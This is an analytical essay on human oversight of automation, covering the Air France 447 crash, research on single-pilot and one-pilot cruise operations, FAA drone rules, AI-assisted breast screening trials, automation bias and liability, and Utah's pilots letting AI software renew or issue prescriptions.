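Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not fly without reliable speeds, so it disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. The other co-pilot saw that they were climbing and told him to go back down, but didn't take over in time. Within about a minute, the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

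The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling fast, and he had to work out what had happened from confusing instruments. The stall warning made this harder. At very low speeds the computers rejected the airspeed data and silenced the warning, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, although valid airspeeds had come back within about a minute.

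The BEA, France's accident investigator, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The cockpit also made it harder for them to check each other, because the two sidesticks on an A330 don't move together and the co-pilot who was monitoring could not feel his colleague pulling back.

The crew satisfied both the command rule and the minimum-crew rule but could not save the aircraft. The accident still suggests that a second pilot can help. The monitoring co-pilot noticed the climb, and with better training and linked controls, that might have been enough.

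### What crews catch

Accident reports leave out the flights on which pilots corrected a problem. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA estimated how many there are in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Observers on routine flights had found that pilots handle an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of them. Airlines made about 244 million flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016, which implies that pilots handled nearly 49 million malfunctions. If human error caused 80% of the 388 accidents in that period, pilots handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident they caused.

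The comparison is a useful corrective, but it overstates the case. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a faulty sensor with a working spare, and would not have led to an accident even if the crew had done nothing. The count also does not separate what two pilots achieve from what one could achieve alone. It does show that crews regularly have to deal with equipment problems, unlike someone who waits months for a single alarm.

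Extra pilots sometimes clearly help. In November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst shortly after take-off from Singapore and damaged many other systems. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit. They spent about 50 minutes working through the failure messages before landing, and everyone on board survived. Unlike the crew of Air France 447, they had time because their aircraft stayed under control.

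Pilots also get support that drivers don't. They practise failures in simulators, and airlines train them to speak up and accept correction, which is known as crew resource management. Checklists divide an emergency into steps that one pilot can read and the other carry out. NASA has run a confidential incident-reporting system since 1976. The FAA generally waives its penalty if a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule reports it within ten days, so regulators hear about near misses that would otherwise go unreported. The pilot's usefulness as an overseer depends heavily on this support, which the command rule doesn't mention.

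### What one pilot would mean

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider two ways of flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, called one-pilot cruise here, one of two pilots would fly alone for long stretches of the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would be alone in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Long-haul flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while others rest, and one-pilot cruise would reduce the number needed.

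EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to research both ideas and judge whether each would be as safe as flying with two pilots. The group published its main conclusions in June 2025. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed one-pilot cruise by first describing how two pilots handle a flight now. They then went through a long list of situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator studies.

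*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the first study, which ran for nine days in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Each crew flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires became gradually more ill, and the pilot had to judge when to call for help. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The captain always took the resting role, because a captain flying alone might have made decisions without involving the other pilot, and because the researchers wanted more variation in when pilots chose to end the one-pilot period.

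When the pilot flying pressed a call button, a researcher brought the captain back to the cockpit, timing the return to take about two minutes. The captain then had to wait 15 minutes before acting or helping with decisions. This wait simulated recovery from sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. The captains had not slept but had been in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, and everyone knew that something would go wrong. The study could reveal kinds of difficulty, but Niedermeier and Buch state that it had too few participants to measure how likely those difficulties were.

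In the medical scenario, pilots who called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the captain returned and they reviewed the decision together. Pilots found the 15-minute wait hard to keep to. Several thought, probably rightly, that it was unrealistic to expect a captain to sit through an emergency without taking part.

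The second study, in an A320 simulator, focused on sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. Crews responded to an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. This is somewhat reassuring, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire broke out, so the study did not test how crews respond when a fire wakes the pilot. Crews also said they found it hard to resume working as a team.

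### A pilot who falls ill

The benefit of a second pilot is clearest when the first can no longer fly. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite NTSB accident data from 1980 to 1989. In charter and other on-demand flying, there were 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. On scheduled airlines there were 51 cases, and in every one the other pilot landed safely. The two groups flew different aircraft, and accident records may omit single pilots who recovered in time, but these factors probably don't account for the whole difference.

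Medical standards for pilots already rely on the second pilot. Under the "1% rule", which S. J. Mitchell and A. D. Evans examined in *Flight Safety and Medical Incapacitation Risk of Airline Pilots* (2004), a pilot may fly with a risk of sudden incapacitation of up to 1% a year. The usual reasoning runs as follows:

- There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 1% a year is about 1.1 in a million per hour.
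- Incapacitation is most dangerous near the ground, which accounts for about a tenth of a typical one-hour flight.
- The other pilot is assumed to fail to recover the aircraft in only one of every hundred such cases.

Multiplying these gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01, or about one fatal accident per billion flight hours. With no second pilot and no automatic system to take over, every incapacitation would be fatal, and the risk would be about 1.1 in a million per hour, a thousand times higher.

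One-pilot cruise would not raise the risk nearly that much, because the autopilot would be flying, the ground would be far below, and a second pilot would be asleep nearby. But somebody or something has to detect that the first pilot needs help. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, averaging a minute and a half. Zon and Roelen found no single instrument that could detect every form of it. Eye trackers may fail with sunglasses or in changing light, and a system that checks for odd control inputs gets little data in cruise, when a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls.

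A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would then wait seven and a half minutes on average for someone to notice. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew at all. Less severe problems are much more common than collapses. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would happen in about one of every 200 one-pilot periods of two and a half hours, with nobody there to notice. The figure is rough, because the survey didn't define the term and answers probably included ordinary tiredness.

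### Waking up, cross-checking and breaks

A sleeping pilot can't take over at once. Earlier studies found that sleep inertia may last up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery poorly. Even the 15-minute recovery period in the A350 study was more than three times as long as the descent of Air France 447. A fixed wait would keep a confused pilot away from the controls, but in a serious emergency it would leave the other pilot alone during the most critical minutes.

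Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid decompression. A resting pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Zon and Roelen could not say whether this was feasible, and they assumed that a suitable aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself.

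The pilot flying would also lose the colleague who checks their work. An aircraft system could check predictable actions, for example by rejecting a landing calculation that uses the wrong weight. It would have more trouble judging the choice of airport when the pilot has to weigh a storm, a sick passenger and a short runway. Pilots can check their own decisions, but whatever misled them the first time may well mislead them again.

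Zon and Roelen also note that a pilot alone in the cockpit could not go to the toilet, because they would have to stay strapped in in case of turbulence. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, while the proposed one-pilot periods last two to two and a half hours. Illness or menstruation can make the need more frequent and less predictable. If the pilot could not wait for a groggy colleague to recover, the aircraft would briefly have nobody fully fit to fly it.

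### What EASA concluded

EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research and with current cockpits as the reference, safety equivalent to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for one-pilot cruise. It did not conclude that one-pilot cruise is unsafe. Manufacturers had not shared details of the systems they planned to use, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would replace a second pilot.

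Existing practice doesn't always keep two pilots awake and at the controls. European guidance already lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery, while the other flies. Pilots are also briefly alone when a colleague goes to the toilet. One-pilot cruise would increase an existing risk rather than create an entirely new one, because it would make these periods longer and a regular part of the plan, and would move the sleeping pilot further from the controls.

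The argument for change is weaker if the change brings little benefit. Zon and Roelen did not expect savings, assuming that legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. Pilots would get more chances to sleep, but Zon and Roelen could not tell whether they would be better rested.

For flights with a single pilot throughout, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck came to a similar conclusion. Near the ground, an aircraft would have to detect the pilot's incapacitation almost instantly and then be able to abandon a take-off or find an airport and land. In practice, it would have to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly watch, perhaps for ten hours, and would be needed mainly for decisions nobody had foreseen, which is very close to the job Bainbridge thought people do worst.

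Putting the second pilot on the ground would not obviously solve the problem. If each ground pilot helped one flight from start to finish, the airline would save no pilot time. If one ground pilot covered several flights and joined in only when something went wrong, they would face the same boredom and sudden rush of work as the pilot in the air. The radio link would also have to be secure and reliable enough to control an airliner.

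### Manufacturers and pilots

Airbus has described one-pilot cruise as an ambition for long-haul flights. Manufacturers argue that, with new procedures and training, modern cockpits already have enough automation for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. In a 2022 presentation that Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise, Airbus listed aims including managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. These aims closely match the hazards in the EASA research, but Airbus has not shown publicly how it would achieve them.

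The main pilots' associations oppose both ideas. The US Air Line Pilots Association published a white paper, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*, in 2019, and has campaigned with European and international pilots' federations to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck. They argue that a second pilot provides checks and help that no available system can replace, and that cost is the real reason for removing one. Pilots and Airbus both have a financial interest in the outcome. The EASA research supports the associations' claim about available systems, but not a claim that no future system could replace the second pilot.

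The dispute made the research sensitive. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and two pilots' federations among those the project consulted, and records that EASA decided the researchers should not appear at public conferences.

EASA had planned rules that would let airlines introduce one-pilot cruise, but only in specially certified aircraft and with mental health screening and support for pilots. The agency now wants to develop "smart cockpit" equipment, including systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and use it first on flights with two pilots. It will reconsider smaller crews only if that experience shows a safety benefit. This order is sensible because a system that misses a drowsy pilot does much less harm when a colleague is in the next seat. But flying with two pilots may also make the equipment look better than it is, because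 the colleague will often deal with a problem before the system has to.

### Drones without a pilot in command

Like the rules for airliners, US rules for small drones began with the idea of a pilot in command. Part 107, which the FAA introduced in 2016, requires a certified remote pilot in command for every flight, and one person may not fill that role for two drones at once. The pilot or an observer must normally keep the drone in view, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains, and flights beyond visual range need an individual waiver. Under these rules, a company delivering thousands of parcels would need many pilots to watch drones that mostly fly themselves.

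In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement for longer flights, called Part 108, which is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House office that reviews regulations had had the final version since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December, but the agency published the proposal almost a year late. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that the final text was not public when the FAA sent it for review, so it may differ from the proposal.

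Under the proposal, responsibility would move from a pilot to the organisation that operates the drones. For operators that need a full certificate, the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and step in if necessary. Neither job would require a pilot's certificate. Operators with larger or riskier fleets would also need a safety management system, and all operators would have to keep flight records and report certain failures to the FAA.

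This puts much of the oversight before and after the flight. An operations supervisor who sees the same fault in several reports can ground the fleet, which a pilot watching one drone could not do. The change is easier to justify for drones than for airliners because nobody is on board. But people may be below, and some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds.

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reviewed public comments on the proposal and found that many operators objected to the loss of manual control. A flight coordinator could give the drone high-level commands, such as to land, but could not steer it directly. The operators argued that this removes a human safeguard and would ground companies whose skilled pilots already fly safely by hand. Their objection is strongest for those companies, which can cite their safety records, and weaker for large fleets, where a coordinator watching many drones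 might not understand what one of them is doing before it hits something.

The proposal would also give pilots of crewed aircraft a new duty. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but in some areas away from airports, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drone. A pilot flying at 100 knots who can spot a small drone 500 metres ahead has less than ten seconds to see it and turn, and a pilot who is looking elsewhere may never see it. The pilot in command would have the duty to give way and the controls to do it, but would often lack the information needed to act in time. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026. Ryan notes that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for keeping drones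 and crewed aircraft apart.

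## Doctors who must sign: breast screening and AI prescriptions

A doctor who signs prescriptions acts before they take effect, at what Baum and Laux call a gate, whereas a coordinator overseeing delivery drones can only step in once a flight is under way. Radiologists also act at a gate in most screening programmes, where a mammogram has no result until someone has read it. Licensing, malpractice and medical device law all help to keep a clinician in this role, for different reasons.

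Licensing law reserves acts such as diagnosing and prescribing for people with approved training. Clinicians mostly qualify once, at the start of their careers, and licensing has little to do with how carefully they make any one decision. Under malpractice law, courts judge whether a doctor took the care over a particular decision that a competent colleague would have taken, but only after harm, and only in the few cases that patients bring. Device law covers the tools, many of which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines before sale. This is the closest the law comes to addressing what a clinician can see.

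### Software that a clinician can check

The Cures Act exempts decision-support software from device regulation only if it advises health professionals rather than patients, does not analyse medical images, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the review condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. A program that suggests a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion may qualify for the exemption. Software that reads mammograms cannot qualify, even if it explains its findings, because it analyses images.

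The FDA has to decide what counts as being able to review a recommendation. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it advises developers to state the software's purpose, the patients it suits and the information it needs, and to describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. A conscientious doctor can use this information to assess a recommendation. But the test concerns only what the doctor could do, so the software will still qualify if its maker intended a proper review, even if a hospital gives its doctors forty seconds for each alert.

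The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions fell outside the part of the exemption that covers recommendations to professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has moved this limit into the independent-review test. The practical result is much the same, but the limit fits better there, since a doctor with no time cannot review a recommendation. The agency still has not defined "time-critical".

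A second change, which matters more to developers, concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In 2022 the FDA considered such software a device. It now says it will generally not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. That spares developers from padding a list with bad choices. It may also weaken the doctor's role if doctors respond like the participants in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, who felt less responsible when the AI left them one option and almost never rejected it.

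Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The guidance also doesn't cover software that deals directly with patients, as Utah's prescribing systems do.

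### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening programmes in Europe usually use double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same images. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader decides. European guidelines recommend double reading, and the rules of Germany's national screening programme require two doctors to read every woman's images independently. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads a mammogram.

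Like the monitoring experiments, screening involves looking for something rare, since only about six women in every thousand turn out to have cancer. A second reader is a better safeguard here than Skitka's second student was in the flight simulator, because both radiologists have the same task and neither has to do arithmetic at the same time. Still, the gain is limited, because a tumour that one radiologist overlooks is often hard for the other to see as well, and some tumours become visible only after the screening. If each reader caught 70% of cancers and they missed them independently, the pair would catch 91%. In the Swedish trial described below, ordinary double reading caught 73.8%.

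*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on how incorrect AI advice affects a radiologist reading alone. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion and showed them ratings presented as an AI's, which the researchers had actually chosen themselves. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

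| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The figures overstate the effect a working system would have on a screening programme. Part of the drop may come from harder images, a real product would seldom be wrong in 30% of cases, and moving a woman up or down one category does not always mean missing a cancer. The experiment predates large studies of real systems, but it is still useful as a warning against relying on experience to prevent automation bias, as regulators and hospitals tend to do.

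### Germany: AI beside both readers

The first of those large studies was PRAIM, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 463,094 women at twelve German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Because the law required two readers, the study kept both and added AI.

The software labelled the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, "normal", and radiologists could see this label from the start. It also had what its makers called a safety net, an alert that prompted the radiologist to look again at a particular spot. If the software rated an examination highly suspicious, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had marked it as unsuspicious.

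Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group where at least one reader used the software, against 5.7 in the group where neither did, an increase of 17.6%. They called back slightly fewer women for further tests in the software group, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The safety net was triggered in 3,959 examinations, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

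Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the study was not a randomised trial, and they may have chosen differently for easy and difficult images. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's own rating and for which radiologists were reading, which deals with the most obvious distortions but can't rule out others. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

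PRAIM also did not follow the women for long enough to count interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. Its data therefore would not reveal a tumour that the software and both readers missed, which matters for the question of removing a reader. Radiologists spent roughly 40% less time on examinations labelled "normal", and the researchers calculated that leaving those examinations to the software would cut total reading by more than half. In the study, however, two people still read each of them.

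### Sweden: one reader for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial, which assigned women at random, did remove a reader from some examinations. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported its final results in January. Half of the 105,934 women had ordinary double reading. For the other half, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

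The reduction in work follows almost directly from the share of examinations that go to two readers. If that share is *d*, each examination needs 1 + *d* readings on average instead of 2, so the number of readings falls by (1 − *d*)/2. With a tenth of examinations in the top category, the reduction is 45%. The actual reduction in the trial was 44%. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports this along with a 29% rise in the number of cancers found. The radiologists working with AI found 338 cancers, and the others found 262.

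Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether the missing second reader mattered. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without (93 cases).

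"Noninferior" means that the trial ruled out a result worse than a limit set beforehand, not that AI reduced interval cancers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Reports that AI led to fewer cancers of the more aggressive subtypes are based on even smaller numbers, 43 with AI against 59 without. These results are encouraging, but the trial was not designed to confirm them.

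Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra tumours must be ones that would otherwise have surfaced at a later screening or never. The trial data can't yet separate the two, so it is unclear how often the extra detections gave women more time and how often they led to treatment women did not need.

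MASAI is much stronger evidence than PRAIM on who has to look at an image. It shows that a programme can drop the second reader for about nine examinations in ten without a large rise in missed cancers, if AI chooses those examinations and helps the remaining reader. It cannot separate the effects of these two uses of AI, because no group had a single reader without AI. It also used one AI system in one part of Sweden, where radiologists had long experience of screening.

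A radiologist still read every image. The trade journal AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results may justify using AI to relieve radiologists' workload, which is a more modest claim than that AI could replace them. The next step would be to leave low-scoring images to the software alone. The argument for this is that cancers are so rare among them that even a good reader would find few. But that reader may also be the only person able to notice if the software began to fail, for example after a clinic bought new X-ray machines. A programme that dropped the reader would need another way to detect such failures, such as having a radiologist regularly read a random sample of the low-scoring images.

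The Swedish results are probably the best evidence available on how many readers a mammogram needs, but a country with a German-style rule would have to change its law to adopt the Swedish arrangement. The German rule requires two human opinions but doesn't specify how closely either reader must look. In PRAIM, two radiologists met the requirement while both saw the same "normal" label.

### What jurors make of a radiologist who overrules the AI

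The remaining reader also works under the threat of a lawsuit, and the AI leaves a record of its findings. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in a written case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the patient had sued. The AI's findings on the same scan varied between versions of the case.

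For the brain bleed, 50.0% of participants sided with the patient when the AI, like the radiologist, had missed it, compared with 72.9% when the AI had caught it and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%. Support for the patient fell when participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, and the drop was clear for the brain bleed and less clear for the cancer.

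These jurors read a short summary alone, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate, so the percentages are not a forecast of real verdicts. The direction of the result is believable, though, and it conflicts with radiologists' job of dismissing false alarms. In PRAIM about 95% of the safety net's alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, and radiologists dismissed nearly three-quarters of all alerts. Most of those dismissals must have been right. But only the wrong ones reach a court, where the alert looks like a warning that the doctor ignored. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to call back every woman the software flags, and a radiologist who does so no longer filters out false alarms.

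Jurors may also care how the radiologist works. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already on screen. Just over half blamed one who had read it first without the AI and then again with it. But in the heart-sound experiment, people who had to give their own answer first did worse once the AI began to fail, so a hospital that chose its routine to reduce blame from jurors would not necessarily get better diagnoses.

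Doctors face a similar pressure when they prescribe. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI had advised a doctor on a drug dose and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors less harshly for following advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose did not protect the doctor in the same way. A doctor who read these findings would learn to agree with the software, at least when it recommends standard care.

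### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In radiology, AI has so far mostly changed how many doctors look at each scan. Utah has tried letting a prescription go out without a doctor reviewing it first. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company for up to twelve months at a time, if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the lines between medical roles are "kind of sacred and legally defined", but that his department redraws such lines all the time (*Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

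According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah cannot waive federal law, so the pilots depend partly on the FDA not intervening.

The first company was Doctronic, whose system went live in January 2026. It renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure and depression, but cannot start a drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms and other medicines. The software then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If it finds no problems, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient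 to one of the company's doctors. The charge is $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Doctors were to withdraw in steps. Under the original terms, which Healthesystems summarises, a doctor approved the first 250 patients' renewals before these went to a pharmacy, and reviewed the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. The state later tightened the first step, and each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can move to the next step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This was an improvement because the original 250 renewals, spread over 190 drugs, came to little more than one each, so the system might have qualified to renew a risky drug that no doctor had ever seen it handle.

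About three months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records no reports of serious safety incidents by then. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk to patients as "minor-to-moderate" at most when the software and the doctors disagreed. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The Office had anecdotes but no robust evidence of benefits. These results all come from software supervised by doctors, so they show little about how it would perform alone.

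### Is a renewal a medical decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the system was live, called in a letter of 20 April for the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who refill without one may spend years on the wrong treatment. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

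In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replies that, in practice, ordinary renewals often wait in a queue until a covering clinician approves them with little individual review. Most states also let a pharmacist refill a long-term drug in an emergency without reaching the prescriber, and Utah's rules allow a 30-day supply.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the board describes the decision a signature is supposed to represent, while the Office describes a clinician who may already be in control only in name. The Office admits that there is no good national data on how closely doctors look at refills, so nobody knows how common this is. Even if it is very common, that could be used to argue either that software would do no worse or that clinicians should have more time.

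The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in the state's comparison. An emergency doctor with no records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Doctronic's software has only a pharmacy record and a typed conversation, and it is used for the kind of care where old test results are most useful. A patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription without causing symptoms, and a pharmacy record won't show it.

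The Office decided against requiring full medical records because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a doctor, and note the reason if they refuse. One of its reasons was that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet later in the same document it asks for recent blood tests before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic, which suggests the list still included some drugs that need monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that the memorandum singled out.

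The Office also weighs the harm of not renewing, citing an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. Refusing a renewal can be dangerous, but people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and the pilot has not yet shown that quicker renewals would prevent any of those deaths.

### A doctor's name on an acne prescription

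In October 2026 Utah went further and let software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The software may choose only from a short list of creams and similar skin treatments. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

Nolla's pilot follows the same pattern as Doctronic's and Legion Health's. Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines. The table draws on ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) for Nolla and on a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for Legion.

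| Pilot | Approval before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | First 250 requests; more than 98% agreement needed | Next 1,000; more than 99% needed | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, by two doctors; 95% agreement needed | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

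Nolla also needs a record free of serious adverse events and the state's written approval before each step. The main measure in all these pilots is how often the software agrees with doctors. Doctronic had reported a match of more than 99% before its launch, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Such figures are less impressive than they look because most people who ask for a renewal probably should get one. If fewer than 2% should not, a program that approved everybody would pass Legion's first test. The useful measure is how often the software catches the patients a doctor would have turned down.

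The doctors also start from the software's proposal. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often agreed with wrong ratings, so some of the agreement in Utah may be automation bias. Having two doctors at Nolla only partly helps, because both see the same proposal. A cleaner test would have some doctors decide from the patient's answers and photographs alone, then compare the results.

After the first stage, the law still requires every prescription to go out under the licence of a physician, who counts as the prescriber but may never have heard of the patient. The Office explains that doctors approve each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In effect, the doctor now approves the design of the system rather than the single case. That can be a sensible use of a doctor's judgement if the doctor really controls the protocol and can stop the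 software. But a doctor hired to lend a licence to a protocol the company wrote is close to being a moral crumple zone.

The state has also tried to keep the companies liable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm from the software's output. Doctronic's terms of service had earlier stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and had capped damages for each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum called for Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and to stop applying the cap to claims over renewals made under the pilot. Companies must now also insure themselves against harm caused by the AI or set money aside for it. An injured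 patient can therefore sue the company as well as the doctor, though no court has yet decided how to divide liability between them.

### What a ten per cent sample can find

In Nolla's last stage, a doctor checks at least a tenth of each month's prescriptions. If the company issues 1,000 in a month and the doctor reads 100 chosen at random, each bad prescription has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. If there are *k* bad ones, the chance that the sample misses them all is about 0.9 to the power *k*.

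If a company issues one bad prescription, the audit has a 90% chance of missing it. If it issues ten, the audit has about a 65% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, about 29 bad prescriptions must already have gone out, or about 59 if the doctor recognises only half of the errors they review. These numbers are similar for large and small companies because the sample grows with the business, but a small company might take a year to issue 29 bad prescriptions and a large one a few days.

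This may be good enough for acne cream. Most mistakes would mean sore skin or a treatment that doesn't work, and patients who react badly will often complain, which triggers a review of their case. The sample is needed mainly to catch errors that patients don't notice, such as another skin disease that the software misdiagnosed as acne. For a blood thinner, 29 undetected errors could include fatal ones, so a state that wanted the same protection would have to check far more than a tenth of cases or concentrate on the riskiest patients.

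The earlier stages have similar limits. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as about 0.6%. Reviewing more patients would narrow this range slowly.

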